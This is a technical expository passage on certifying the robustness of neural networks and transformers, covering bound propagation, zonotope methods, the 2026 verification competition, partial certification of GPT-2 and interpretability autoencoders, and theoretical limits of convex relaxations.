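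The new bounds help some networks more than others. Wei and colleagues trained three small classifiers of handwritten digits with attention layers. For the middle one, when each pixel could change by up to 5/256, the share of pictures certified rose from 30% with the old linear bounds to 72% with the best new ones. On a sentiment transformer, the share certified rose only from 45.0% to 47.2% with a perturbation of 0.1 to the embeddings, and all versions of the bounds certified 68.8% with a perturbation of 0.02. No version was best in every test, so there is reason to try several.

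Bounding each attention weight separately also loses precision, and better curves don't fix this. The weights at a position always sum to 1, but a verifier that bounds them separately doesn't enforce that. Suppose the two values to be averaged are 9 and 11, so any weighted average lies between them. If each weight can independently be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, the computed range for the result is 2.4 to 17.6. If the verifier uses the fact that the second weight is 1 − p, where p is the first, the result is 11 − 2p, which lies between 9.2 and 10.8. Even the tighter bounds of Wei and colleagues, applied to each weight separately, allow the two weights to sum to anything from 0.65 to 1.33. They note that the 2020 method did not use the constraint, while the zonotope verifier that followed a year later enforced it explicitly.

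### Layer normalisation and other substitutions

In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean is linear and causes no trouble. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same problem as x − x, but worse, because the numerator and denominator both come from the same vector.

A vector with two entries is enough to see it. After the subtraction the entries are t and −t, and the standard deviation is the absolute value of t. If t lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the first normalised entry is t/t, which is always 1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately finds a range from 0.33 to 3. If t could be zero, there would be no upper limit at all. (In practice models add a tiny constant before they divide, which makes the limit finite but very large.)

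A common way to avoid the difficult division in layer normalisation is to change the model. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, trained their standard test models with a normalisation that leaves out the variance, which removes the division. Their classifiers still reach 82 to 83% accuracy on one sentiment dataset and 91% on another, so the simpler version works well enough at this size. But the certificates hold only for the simplified models, not for a model trained with ordinary layer normalisation, even one with the same number of layers and the same predictions on the test set.

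Softmax can also be replaced with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function that still turns scores into weights adding up to 1. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used this piecewise linearity to write the search for the largest safe perturbation as an exact optimisation problem, with integer variables to select the pieces and quadratic constraints for the products. They applied the method to lane departure warning in cars and were surprised to find that the transformers were not necessarily more robust than plain networks. Liu and colleagues describe this exact approach as less scalable than linear bounds.

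### Zonotopes for attention

The zonotope verifier was DeepT, which Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues presented in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021). Zonotopes handle a product by multiplying it out. In the running example x = 2 + ε1 and y = 3 + ε2, so

xy = 6 + 3·ε1 + 2·ε2 + ε1·ε2.

The last term is not linear, but it lies between −1 and 1, so a new noise symbol can replace it. The error at the midpoint is again 1 in each direction. The bounds are tighter if x and y depend on the same symbol. For x = 2 + ε1 and y = 3 + ε1, the last term is ε1², which can't be negative, so the error range shrinks from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Queries and keys often share symbols because all the uncertainty in the sentence comes from the same word.

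Ordinary zonotopes fit only one of the three norms. Their noise symbols vary independently between −1 and 1, so they describe an ℓ∞ ball exactly but replace an ℓ2 ball with the box around it. With the earlier coefficients 3 and −4, the box would allow a fall of 0.7, although the largest possible fall is 0.5. With 256 entries and equal coefficients, the box would overstate the fall by a factor of 16. DeepT fixes this with the multi-norm zonotope, which adds symbols with a joint limit, for example that their squares add up to at most 1.

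Bonaert and colleagues reported that DeepT certified radii on average 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. Huang and colleagues consider DeepT much more efficient than the 2020 method with full backward propagation, but no better at verification. The two groups may be comparing DeepT with different versions of the 2020 method, which also has a faster, less precise variant that mixes backward and forward steps. In either case, the factor of 28 reflects how loose the earlier verifier's bounds were as much as how good DeepT is.

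DeepT also certified sentences against an attacker who can replace every word with any of its synonyms. Ten words with three options each make 59,049 sentences, and each additional word triples the number. One shape can cover all the combinations. Bonaert and colleagues had a high success rate on long sequences where checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### Bounds tuned to the property

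Huang and colleagues point out that the verifier has to show that the score difference stays positive at its lowest point, so the error at that point matters rather than the average error. In the running example, suppose the lowest point occurs at x = 3 and y = 4, and the proof needs a lower bound on the product. Then 2x + y − 2 is too low by 4, while 4x + 3y − 12 is exact. If the lowest point occurs at x = 1 and y = 2, the first bound is exact and the second is too low by 4. The lowest point is not known in advance, and it differs from one sentence to the next.

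Their answer is to make the bounds adjustable. Any weighted average of two sound lower bounds is itself a sound lower bound, so for every w between 0 and 1

xy ≥ (1 − w)·(2x + y − 2) + w·(4x + 3y − 12).

With w = 0 this is the 2020 bound, and with w = 0.5 it is 3x + 2y − 7. Every plane equals 5 at the midpoint and has an average error of 1, but their slopes differ, so they are accurate in different parts of the rectangle. The upper bounds work the same way.

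Huang and colleagues also tried a second family. They first derived a curved lower bound, which in the example is

3x + 2y − 7 + ½(x + y − 5)².

This curved lower bound is exact at all four corners and has an average error of only 2/3. Tracing backwards requires linear bounds, so the curved bound can't be used directly. But because it bends upwards, any plane that touches it from below is a sound linear bound, and the verifier can choose where the plane touches.

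For a single product, this family is the weaker one. The plane that touches the curve at x = 2.5 and y = 3.5 is 4x + 3y − 12.5, and the first family contains 4x + 3y − 12, which has the same tilt and is 0.5 higher everywhere. The same algebra works for any ranges and any point of contact, so some plane from the first family is always at least as high over the whole rectangle.

The verifier tunes the weights w by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. It starts close to the 2020 bounds and adjusts the weights to raise the lower limit of the score difference. To keep each weight in its allowed range, it adjusts an unrestricted number and passes it through an S-shaped function. If the lower limit becomes positive, the proof is complete.

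Huang and colleagues tested both families on models with one, two or three attention layers, trained on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews. They perturbed one word at a time in 20 correctly classified sentences from each dataset, which made 60 test cases for each Yelp model and 50 for each SST model. The models had about 92% accuracy on Yelp and 84% on SST. Here are the average certified radii, first with the 2020 bounds and then with the tuned weighted averages.

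| Data and attention layers | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 1.156 → 1.275 | 0.3065 → 0.3232 | 0.0262 → 0.0275 |
| Yelp, 2 | 1.081 → 1.141 | 0.2109 → 0.2213 | 0.0164 → 0.0173 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.653 → 0.715 | 0.1300 → 0.1415 | 0.0103 → 0.0112 |
| SST, 1 | 2.859 → 2.868 | 0.4657 → 0.4680 | 0.0346 → 0.0348 |
| SST, 2 | 2.056 → 2.124 | 0.3291 → 0.3362 | 0.0244 → 0.0249 |
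| SST, 3 | 1.505 → 1.554 | 0.2706 → 0.2786 | 0.0204 → 0.0210 |

The gains are consistent but small, from 0.3% to about 10%. On the three-layer Yelp model, the tuned averages gave the largest radius in 58 of 60 cases. On the one-layer SST model, they roughly matched the 2020 bounds. In theory the tuned averages can never do worse than the 2020 bounds, which are one of their possible settings, but the search can get stuck at a poor setting. The touching planes did worse than the tuned averages in every row, and on the one-layer SST model they also did worse than the 2020 bounds.

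The certified radii also shrink by roughly 40 to 60% as the number of layers grows from one to three. Looser bounds may be the cause, but each row is a different trained model, so the deeper ones might actually be more fragile.

On the three-layer models, one query tested one radius for one word in one sentence, and took up to 100 seconds with tuning and up to 21 seconds without. Finding a certified radius took about 15 queries, so a single word in a single sentence could take up to 25 minutes with tuning. Huang and colleagues also ran tests with two perturbed words, but not with more than three, because the radii would have become too small to compare the methods. They did not try larger pretrained models, citing the limitations of current verification techniques and their limited GPU resources. They expect the advantage of tuning to grow with model size, but the radii in the table show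 no clear trend of that kind. Their better evidence is a separate measurement on the three-layer models, in which tuning narrowed the ranges inside the network more with each successive layer.

Deeper models bear them out to some extent. Liu and colleagues arrived at the same weighted averages by another route. The best lower bound on a product is the larger of the two planes at each point, and the larger of two numbers a and b is a + ReLU(b − a). So they could take the adjustable lower line for ReLU from the previous generation of verifiers and apply it here, and its slope plays exactly the part of w. Besides tuning the slope, they tried DeepPoly's quick rule for choosing between 0 and 1. (With plain interval limits on x and y, the ReLU's input range always extends equally far on both sides of zero, from −4 to 4 in the running example, so the rule needs either tighter limits or a tie-break.)

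The experiments used models with one, two, three and six layers and a hidden size of 512, and also TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, again with one perturbed word. With one layer, the tuned bounds did about as well as the 2020 ones. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT it was up to 2.7 times as large. These figures are best cases, not averages, so they can't be compared directly with the 10% in the table. In one of the 1,400 tasks, the tuned bounds did worse than the untuned ones.

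Liu and colleagues also combined their method with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on a three-layer model. At a fixed radius, the softmax bounds raised the lower limit of the score difference by 1.2% on average, the tuned products by 0.5%, and the two together by 1.6%. The gains were nearly additive but small in this test. Tuning also increased the average time per task on the six-layer SST model from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

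## How large a language model has been certified so far?

The answer depends on what counts as "certified". The verifiers in the previous section handled whole sentiment classifiers of up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, whose original version has about 14.5 million parameters. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the published guarantees about the next token rest partly on sampling. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, but at that size they verified separate networks that help people interpret the model, not the model's own layers.

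Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to certify. The difficulty also depends on how many input numbers can vary, by how much, and what the verifier has to prove about the output.

### The 2026 competition

All tools in the annual verification competition face the same problems. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The largest machine had a 24 GB graphics card. The rules allow six hours in total for each benchmark, a set of related problems.

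Alpha-beta-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT, which uses several kinds of zonotope, came third with 1,814. As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound.

Across the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Here are its results on some of the benchmarks.

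| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Generated road pictures | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | at least 41% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | at least 89% |

The last two figures are lower limits calculated from the totals. Alpha-beta-CROWN left 209 problems unsettled, and at least 91 of those came from other benchmarks, so at most 118 came from safeNLP. The same limit of 118 applies to the vision transformers.

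The largest of the road-picture networks is many times the size of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, but only five of its inputs vary. One is a distance, and the other four are random values that control the scenery. Each network draws a picture of a car at the requested distance and then estimates the distance from that picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Because so few inputs vary, it can split the input set into small pieces. The image classifier with 138 million parameters has only 18 verification problems, some of which change the whole picture.

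The transformers in the competition are far smaller, with only two or three layers. They use a simpler normalisation than usual and classify small pictures with about 60% accuracy. Each pixel may change by at most 1/255. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, removed the pictures that a basic verifier could certify and those for which an attack succeeded, so the remaining problems are harder than average.

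The safeNLP proofs do not cover a language model either. Sentence-BERT, a language model that represents a whole sentence as one vector, prepares the input, but the proofs cover only the classifier that follows. This classifier takes 30 numbers, passes them through 128 ReLU neurons and chooses between two classes. In one of the two datasets, it decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's developers varied each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a chatbot rephrase it, then drew the smallest box around the resulting vectors. A certificate covers every point in that box. But Sentence-BERT is outside the proof, so a new paraphrase could produce a vector outside the box, where the certificate would not apply.

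### Keeping the products

To get from these sizes to GPT-2, a verifier needs a better way to handle attention. Ladner, Mhadhbi and Althoff had tried polynomial zonotopes in *Towards formally verifying LLMs* (2025), on purpose-built classifiers with up to ten layers but far fewer than a million parameters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed the idea further. (They work at the Technical University of Munich and are not the group behind CROWN.)

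Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope keeps the product of two noise symbols instead of replacing it with a new symbol. This helps when the verifier compares two attention scores that share a query. Suppose the query is 2 + ε1 and the keys are 3 + ε2 and 1 + ε2, since both keys depend on the same uncertain input. The scores are

6 + 3·ε1 + 2·ε2 + ε1·ε2 and 2 + ε1 + 2·ε2 + ε1·ε2.

Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 4 + 2·ε1, so the first always exceeds the second by at least 2. An ordinary zonotope would replace the two products with two unrelated symbols, which can't cancel. Its range for the difference would be 0 to 8, so it couldn't rule out a tie.

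A constrained polynomial zonotope can also include equations that the symbols must satisfy, such as the rule that attention weights sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three weights, in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. If the weights vary independently, the second can equal the first. But if they must sum to 1, the only possible weights are the lower limits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first exceeds the second by 0.2.

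The verifier can skip softmax for some properties. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the token with the highest score also gets the most attention. The verifier can therefore prove that the same token always gets the most attention by comparing only the scores.

The drawback is that multiplication produces many terms. Multiplying two expressions with 100 terms each gives 10,000, so the tool keeps the largest and merges the rest into ordinary error terms. This is not enough for deep models. When Zhang and colleagues propagated their shapes through a four-layer test model one layer at a time, they could certify the most-attended token in only 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth. On GPT-2 small, they could not certify it in any case in the second layer.

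They therefore treat all the earlier layers as a single function f and approximate it by a linear function around the original input x:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + J·δ + error.

Here δ is the perturbation, and J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how much a small change in each input number changes each output number. For eight tokens of GPT-2 small, J has 8 × 768 = 6,144 columns. The tool keeps the 128 largest and adds the rest to the error. This stops the number of terms from growing with each layer, but the result now depends on the size of the error.

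### Guarantees for GPT-2

The strongest property Zhang and colleagues consider is that GPT-2 small's most probable next token stays the same even if every entry of every token's embedding changes by up to ε at once.

The analysis computes slopes only for the 20 most probable tokens, because computing them for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would take too long. For the others it uses a cruder bound. A token's score is the product of the model's final vector with a fixed vector for that token, so if the final vector moves by at most R, the score can rise by at most R times the length of the token's vector. The check succeeds if no other token can score higher than the original one.

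The tests covered 50 prompts at three perturbation sizes and took about 22 seconds per prompt. Each prompt was also attacked to look for a perturbation that changes the next token.

| ε | Passed the full check | Withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 0.001 | 46 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 0.002 | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

At ε = 0.002, Zhang and colleagues also report that 45 of 50 prompts passed the comparison with the 20 most probable tokens. They inferred this number from the table by assuming that the 25 prompts that withstood the attack but failed the full check had failed only its cruder part. The other 20 of the 45 passed the full check, which covers the whole vocabulary.

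The other tests check whether, for a given attention head and position, the same token receives the most attention for every input in the set. At ε = 0.001, the tool certified this for 70.2% of cases in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 47.9% in the second and 27.1% in the third. The attacks failed in 72.7%, 78.1% and 62.5% of cases, so the property may hold in slightly more cases than the tool certified in the first layer, and in many more in the second and third. The third-layer figure comes from a single prompt.

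On the second layer of GPT-2 medium, the tool certified 41.1% of cases at ε = 0.0005, and each of the three prompts took about 2,700 seconds. Doubling ε cut the rate to 13.5%. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters in 24 layers, but the test uses only the first layer and the queries and keys of the second, which have roughly 15 million parameters. The test certifies that the same token keeps the most attention in one head. This is weaker than the property about the next token, because the model's answer can change even when that token stays the same.

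All these perturbations are very small compared with a change of word. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a two-layer model with 4.4 million parameters. Even the closest pair of tokens differs by 0.030 in some entry, 15 times the largest ε in the table. For the median token, the nearest neighbour is 0.106 away. They did not measure these distances for GPT-2, whose embeddings may have a different scale, but their certificates cover continuous changes to the embeddings, not synonyms.

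With larger perturbations, the property is often false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the next token in 21% of cases. No verifier could prove stability in those cases, however tight its bounds.

### Sampled error terms

The slopes in J are exact at the original input, but they change as the input moves, and the error term has to cover the largest change anywhere in the input set. Zhang and colleagues could not compute a tight limit on that change, so they calculate the slopes at 30 perturbed inputs, take the largest change they find and add an allowance for changes between those points. They estimate R similarly, from 20 sampled perturbations, and double the result as a safety margin.

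An earlier version multiplied R by 1.5 and certified two prompts for which an attack then changed the next token. With a factor of 2, the false certificates disappeared, and the success rate at ε = 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%.

So the next-token results and the attention results beyond the first layer are not strict certificates. They are closer to SobolBox's "high-confidence but unsound" verdicts. The tool would give a proof if the error estimate were large enough, but nobody has proved that it is.

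Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call all their results sound. They point out that attacks found no counterexample in 450 combinations of sample and ε on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. But they used 150 of those, the GPT-2 combinations, to choose the safety factor, so the test is weaker than it seems. They also give a formula for a rigorous limit on the linearisation error. On the four-layer test model, their sampled estimate was never more than 1.33% of that limit, but this does not show that the estimate is safe, because the true error could lie between the two. Using the formula would give a real proof, but with an error term at least 75 times as large, which would probably leave few properties certified.

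The first-layer attention results do not need this estimate, but another result from the same experiment is worrying. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the most-attended token always keeps at least 20% of the attention. At ε = 0.001, their tool certified this in 95.4% of cases, but the property withstood the attack in only 89.0%. At ε = 0.005, the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. A sound verifier never certifies a property that an attack can break, so if both percentages refer to the same cases, at least 6% of them at the smaller ε and at least 40% at the larger had false certificates. Zhang and colleagues count this result in favour of their method, but it looks more like a bug in the program or in the comparison. The figures for the most-attended token show no such contradiction on GPT-2.

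Other researchers are also working on models of this kind. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. Duong and Nguyen also entered NeuralSAT, the tool that came fourth in the competition.

### Parts of billion-parameter models

Ladner and Althoff instead targeted sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers train because the vectors inside a language model are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder turns a vector into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the few that are active. People label the features and use them to interpret the model. A transcoder works similarly, but it approximates the output of one of the model's feed-forward networks.

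The property requires every entry of the autoencoder's output to be within δ of the same entry of its input, for every vector in a given box. A smaller δ means a more faithful copy. For a transcoder, the verifier bounds the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the feed-forward network.

The model's own layers therefore appear in the transcoder property but not in the autoencoder property. Ladner and Althoff report transcoder bounds for GPT-2. For the larger models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen), they report only autoencoder bounds.

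To build the boxes, they took sentences from Wikipedia articles and chose a word with many meanings in each sentence. They then paraphrased the text before that word. The mildest paraphrases replaced one word with a synonym, stronger ones replaced all the content words, and the strongest were rewritten by a language model. They ran each version through the real model, recorded the vector at the chosen word in a given layer, and drew the smallest box around these vectors. Their bounds are sound for every vector inside the box, but the box isn't guaranteed to contain the vectors of paraphrases they didn't try.

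The autoencoder for a single layer of Llama has 131,072 features and about 537 million weights, over four times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. But it has only one nonlinear step, with a linear map on either side. For a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every feature before that step. The verifier uses these ranges to choose a slope and an error interval for each feature. It can then multiply the two linear maps and the slopes into one matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, so it never has to build a zonotope in 131,072 dimensions. This reduces the computation by a factor of 64.

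Llama's autoencoder adds a complication because it keeps only the 32 largest features and sets the rest to zero. Over a whole box, some features are always among the 32, some never are, and the others are undecided. The verifier bounds the undecided ones by assuming the worst possible selection for each output. At layer 1, 5,336 features were undecided with one synonym, rising to 131,037 with full rewriting, which is almost all the features.

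Even so, the bounds at that layer were usable. For one synonym, the median verified δ was 0.225, while attacks found differences with a median of 0.055. For full rewriting, the medians were 1.935 and 0.187. The true worst case lies between the attack's value and the verified one. Verifying one sentence at one layer typically took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop with a graphics card.

Results were worse at deeper layers in every model. In GPT-2, both the verified bound and the differences found by attacks grew with depth, so loose bounds are not the only cause. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut its verified δ by about 90%, but the median δ was still around 50.

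Ladner and Althoff want to combine such results into a proof about a whole model. This would require the verifier to show that every vector leaving one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. The boxes are currently too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, and enlarging them loosens the bounds. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

The table lists the main results on text, including one for a complete BERT-tiny sentiment classifier. In the BERT-tiny and GPT-2 rows, the perturbation is the largest change to each embedding entry.

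| Network | Parameters | Property | Perturbation | Success | Time per case | Sampled error estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifier | 4,000 | Sentence keeps its class | Box around sentence variants | at least 89% settled | 20 s limit | No |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Sentiment stays the same | 0.002 | 95 of 100 | 0.7 s | Yes |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 124 million in the full model | Same token gets most attention | 0.001 | 70.2% | about 5 s | No |
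| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Next token stays the same | 0.002 | 20 of 50 | about 22 s | Yes |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 355 million in the full model | Same token gets most attention | 0.0005 | 41.1% | about 2,700 s | Yes |
| Autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B, layer 1 | 537 million, for a model of 1.2 billion | Copy differs by at most δ | Box around one-synonym variants | median δ of 0.225 | about 84 s | No |

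## Why do the proofs fail as networks grow?

Some proofs fail because the property is false. But attacks also failed to break many of the attention properties that went uncertified on GPT-2 small, so those properties are probably true. Loose bounds are one possible reason they went unproved. A verifier can avoid loose bounds by splitting the problem into cases until each one is exact, but then there may be too many cases to finish. It can also run out of memory, because it can need thousands of times more than the network's weights do.

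### How bounds widen from layer to layer

Take the two neurons from the earlier example, y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose the next layer adds them:

z = y1 + y2 = 2·x1.

The true range of z is [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic bounds y1 and y2 each by [−2, 2], so it bounds z by [−4, 4], which is twice as wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses this example to explain why CROWN, which gets exactly [−2, 2], gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic.

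Any change in x2 that raises y1 lowers y2 by the same amount, so the two changes cancel in z. Intervals don't record this link, so the verifier has to allow for each neuron taking its worst value at the same time.

The loss compounds with depth. If the second layer also computes y1 − y2, which is 2·x2, the two layers together double each input. Repeating this pair for 20 layers gives a true range of [−1024, 1024], but the intervals double at every layer and reach about ±1,050,000. If we divide all the weights by √2, the 20 layers return the inputs unchanged, so the true output range is [−1, 1], but intervals still give [−1024, 1024].

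Vorobyov and Ilyushin give ρ^k as the general rate at which interval widths grow over k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius (the long-run growth factor) of the weight matrix with all its minus signs removed. For the matrix above, ρ is 2, but the spectral radius with the minus sign left in is only √2. Minus signs allow errors to cancel, and interval widths don't account for that cancellation.

Wide layers can make this worse. Some matrices of the same kind have 4,096 rows, with every entry either 1 or −1. Two such layers multiply each input by 4,096, but interval bounds widen by a factor of 4,096², so the bounds become another 4,096 times too wide every two layers. This example is close to the worst possible, and trained weights are less regular.

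Linear bounds are exact on all these networks because the networks have no ReLUs. With ReLUs, linear bounds lose precision too, and the losses compound from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron's input actually lies between 1 and 5. The neuron is stable and needs no relaxation. But if loose bounds from earlier layers put the input between −1 and 7, the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable. At an input of 1, the relaxation's upper line then allows an output of 1.75 instead of 1. The next layer starts from wider ranges, and more of its neurons become unstable.

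Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals on digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. The effect on the final bounds grew quickly with depth. With two layers, they matched those of ordinary CROWN up to rounding. With four layers, the lower bounds differed by up to 5.64, and with six layers by up to 792.

### Better relaxations

The proofs may fail simply because the shapes are too crude. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested this by finding a limit on how tight the bounds could be for a family of methods that relax one nonlinear operation at a time, including intervals, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN. They proved that none of these methods can give tighter bounds than a verifier that uses the smallest convex region for each operation, which for ReLU is the triangle.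 They then computed this limit by solving linear programs for every neuron on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

The table covers networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, tested on handwritten digits. The last three columns give the share of test pictures that each method failed to certify.

| Training | Perturbation | Attack succeeds | Exact solver, one hour | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast relaxation |
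|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked pictures | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To suit the verifier | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the middle row, the exact solver certified 27 percentage points more of the pictures than the best relaxation did. The property is true for all of those additional pictures, so the relaxation failed on them only because it was too loose. Twenty-two CPU-years of linear programming closed only a small part of the gap. Salman and colleagues also found that, for networks tested on digits and not trained to suit the verifier, the smallest perturbations an attack could find were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii.

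This barrier applies only to methods that look at the range of a neuron's total input and at nothing else. The function max(x1, x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1, shows what they miss. A network can compute it as

x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and we want an upper bound on ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5. Adding x2 gives a bound of 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. But x1 is at most 1, so the ReLU is also at most 1 − x2, and the sum is therefore at most 1. This extra inequality uses x2 by itself as well as the difference x1 − x2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) developed fast methods that also get past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time, and its propagation method surpassed the strongest algorithm possible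 within the barrier.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that however we write max as a finite ReLU network, the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds on some box of inputs. This is surprising because max never falls when an input rises, so we can find its exact range over any box by running the network at the box's lowest and highest corners.

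Exact analysis is possible more often for functions of a single variable. Every piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls can be computed by some network that interval analysis handles exactly, but no such network exists for |x|. Linear bounds also make exact analysis possible for convex functions like |x|, and relaxations that treat several neurons together make it possible for every piecewise linear function of one variable.

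### A limit for all convex shapes

The obvious next step is to relax a whole layer jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that this is not enough either, and checked their proofs by computer in Lean. In their example, the first layers of a network turn two inputs into a pair (u1, u2). Some inputs produce (2, 0) and others (0, 2), but none produces (1, 1), the point halfway between. The remaining layers compute

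|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

The minimum of this value over all the pairs that really occur is 1, but at (1, 1) it is 0. The point (1, 1) is midway between two of the true pairs, so every convex shape that covers the true pairs also contains it. The verifier therefore can't prove a lower limit above 0, which is an error of 1. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000.

Relaxing several layers together instead of one at a time can avoid this in some networks, but not in all. Mao and colleagues pad the network with layers that copy their input, until its two halves are too far apart to be relaxed together. For any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, there is a network on which the method's error is arbitrarily large. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh.

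The verifier can restore exactness by splitting the input set into pieces whose images stay convex through every layer, because the joint relaxation is exact on each such piece. In one of the paper's examples, this takes exponentially fewer pieces than branch and bound with DeepPoly, so the stronger relaxation could still be worth the computation as part of a larger search. The theorem doesn't cover the polynomial zonotopes used on GPT-2, which can describe non-convex sets, though they have their own difficulty with multiplying terms.

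Semidefinite programming, another alternative to linear bounds, keeps information about products of pairs of neurons but takes much more computation. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) notes that semidefinite relaxations also loosen as networks get deeper, and that a verifier has to solve a separate problem for each class that might overtake the correct one. For a language model with a vocabulary of 160,000, the verifier would have to solve up to 159,999 problems for one next token.

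### Networks that intervals can handle

In 2020, as Baader and colleagues recount, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a more encouraging theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error ε, some ReLU network approximates the function so that interval analysis of the network gives the function's range on every box to within ε. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) addresses the same question for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic, as real ones do.

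Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) then proved a result that seems to contradict their earlier one. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* considers three data points on a line, with −2 and 2 labeled negative and 0 labeled positive. It shows that no single ReLU network lets interval arithmetic prove, for every radius below 1, that each point keeps its label when shifted by up to that radius.

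The two results are compatible because the requirement to prove "every radius below 1" is very strict. A network that meets it has to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it is exactly 0 at −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that interval analysis then gives an output range containing 0 for some smaller interval strictly between −1 and 1, so the proof fails there. The proof works if a radius of 0.99 is enough. The function 1 − |x| is then at least 0.01 away from zero at every point the proof must cover, so a network with ε = 0.005 passes.

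Interval analysis is even more limited on networks with one hidden layer. When nine or more points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, it can't prove that any of these networks are robust within a radius of 0.5 of every point, even though they can be robust on any number of such points.

So good bounds don't require a weak function, at least in principle. But the existence theorem doesn't guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it, and it doesn't help with a network that is already trained. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting arbitrary networks into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

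### Searching for a counterexample

Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the solver Reluplex, proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses like "x or y or not z", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true.

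A simple translation needs only one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the clause above, the network computes

1 − ReLU(z − x − y),

which is 0 if x and y are false and z is true, and 1 for the other seven combinations. To exclude values like 0.5, the network also computes |2x − 1| for each variable, which takes two ReLUs and equals 1 only at 0 and 1. With n variables and m clauses, the sum of all these terms is at most n + m, and it reaches n + m only if the inputs satisfy the whole formula. The specification "the output is always below n + m" is therefore true exactly when the formula has no solution. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network of 600 ReLUs.

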